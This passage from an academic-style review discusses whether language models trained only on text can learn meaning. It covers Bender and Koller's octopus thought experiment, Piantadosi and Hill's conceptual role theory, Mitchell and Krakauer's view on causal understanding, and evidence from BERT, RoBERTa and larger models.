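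Her account would be weaker if a model used roles as consistently as nouns even though roles had added little to its predictions during training. Testing this would require estimating how much each cue helps prediction in the training text. Her more specific doubt about negation already looks too strong for RoBERTa-large, which was trained to fill in blanks and changes its answer after "not" in most of Kletz and colleagues' sentence pairs.

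### Bender and Koller: form without meaning

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, make a stronger claim, that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning. Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is a relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to convey:

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Bender and Koller define understanding an expression as recovering the intent behind it. "Open the window!", for example, expresses a wish about a window, which is an object outside language. They argue that a text corpus doesn't provide enough information to learn how expressions and intents are paired, because it contains only the expressions.

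They illustrate this with two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it learns to predict one speaker's replies. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers in that person's place.

The octopus can handle small talk. When the other islander describes a catapult for coconuts, it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" without being detected, because similar messages received that reply before. Then a bear attacks, and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what the words refer to. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar plea, it generated the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

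They accept that BERT has probably learned what they call an incomplete reflection of meaning. This could include the connection between kisses, lipstick and red marks, so a high score on the lipstick set wouldn't refute their claim about training, and BERT's low score doesn't confirm it.

Their argument does imply, however, that a system that has learned only form should eventually respond differently from someone who knows the world, because people keep finding new things to talk about. If a model trained only on text kept giving workable answers about newly invented physical events, such as which unfamiliar object could stop a bear, that would count against their argument. GPT-3 on average rated leaves above water as pillow filling, which is a small step in that direction, but it only had to compare given endings.

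In another thought experiment, a system learns from English text and from a separate collection of photos, with nothing to connect them. Bender and Koller argue that it could not answer a question about the dogs in a picture, because the text contains no information about which things the words refer to. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, give a reason to doubt this. They measured how similar categories such as cats, dogs and airplanes are to one another in an image model, and again in a language model. Then they looked for the matching $\pi$ between the two sets that best preserves these similarities:

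$$\pi^* = \arg\min_{\pi} \sum_{i,j} l\left(X_{ij}, Y_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}\right)$$

$X_{ij}$ is the similarity between image categories $i$ and $j$, $Y$ contains the similarities between text categories, and $l$ measures how much the two differ. Cats should be closer to dogs than to airplanes in both models. Ten categories allow more than 3.6 million matchings, but the method did better than chance for many sets of categories without any paired examples.

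Relations among words therefore carry some information about which things they name. But accuracy depended heavily on the choice of categories, and the researchers had already grouped the images into those categories. The experiment also matched kinds of objects, which is much easier than identifying who is doing what to whom in a picture.

### Piantadosi and Hill: meaning from relations

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, defend conceptual role theory, which holds that a concept's relations to other concepts largely determine its meaning. They reject the idea that meaning has to come from reference, the connection between words and things. For example, a postage stamp could be made of glass or exist only online, and people would still recognize it by its role in paying for a letter to be delivered.

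People's concepts influence what they write, so text contains evidence of how those concepts are related, much as the moon's movements are evidence of gravity. Piantadosi and Hill agree that Bender and Koller's hypothetical octopus, which learns language only from messages, couldn't pick out a coconut. They think it has part of the concept, just as people had a concept of water before they knew its chemical composition.

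They also point out that words like "justice" have no obvious object to refer to. This objection to Bender and Koller is weaker than it seems, because their definition already allows intents about abstract or imagined worlds. The real disagreement is whether relations among concepts can amount to meaning without any connection to something outside language.

Piantadosi and Hill argue that we can tell what a system means only from how its internal states relate to one another, not from its training data, architecture or objective. A single completion is therefore weak evidence of whether a model understands an event. A model that has the concept of buying should also infer that the buyer of a laptop now has the laptop and the seller has the money, and it should reverse both when the two swap roles. If even models trained on far more text kept failing to connect such facts, that would count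 against Piantadosi and Hill's claim that text can teach these relations.

Some masked models do fail in this way, as RoBERTa-large did when it gave contradictory answers about which of two objects is larger. In *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, Porada (2025) found a related problem in systems based on language models, which judged an event's plausibility inconsistently when more general or more specific concepts replaced its participants. These failures are evidence against attributing complete concepts to those models, but they don't settle whether meaning consists of such relations.

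### Mitchell and Krakauer: correlations or causes

Some of the disagreement is about what "understanding" means. Mitchell and Krakauer cite a 2022 survey of 480 language-processing researchers, in which 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could one day understand language "in some non-trivial sense" and 49% disagreed.

In one sense, understanding requires concepts that include causes, which let a person learn from little data, predict what an action will do, and consider what would have happened otherwise. Mitchell and Krakauer thought the language models of the time largely lacked such concepts. But they also asked whether enormous systems of correlations could produce equivalent abilities, or even amount to a new, nonhuman form of understanding.

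Changing a cause in a story could help distinguish these possibilities. Suppose the story about Albert and the snowed-in car adds that every shovel has broken, but that warm water melts the snow at once. His father should now be more likely to hand him a bucket than a shovel, although snow on a drive is still associated with shovels. If a model consistently completed many new stories like this correctly, as well as the unchanged versions, that would be evidence against the view that it has learned only superficial correlations. It would be evidence against a causal model if the model succeeded only on the unchanged versions. If correlations were enough for all such cases, the remaining dispute would be about whether to call the result understanding.

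### What larger systems show about the training objective

Today's far larger word-prediction systems can do much that we would not expect from simple pattern matching. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, report that these systems resolve many implicatures, such as the faint praise in saying only that a colleague is always on time. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, gave GPT-4o, Qwen, OLMo and Llama models descriptions of invented languages, with no examples of correct output and with rules that often conflicted with familiar word patterns. The models followed the rules to some extent in all three kinds of task, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that the models form abstractions based on the meaning of the instructions, but don't claim that this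 is equivalent to human understanding.

The Llama model is the most relevant to claims about the training objective because it was a base model, without the instruction training that chat models receive. Its results were weaker, but they suggest that learning to predict words doesn't in itself limit a network to superficial patterns. Bender and Koller could still reply that it has learned only a richer reflection of meaning.

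None of this settles what BERT understands. A much larger network trained on far more text may learn things from prediction that BERT did not. Even models trained to fill in blanks don't all learn the same things, since RoBERTa-large handles "not" much better than BERT-base does.
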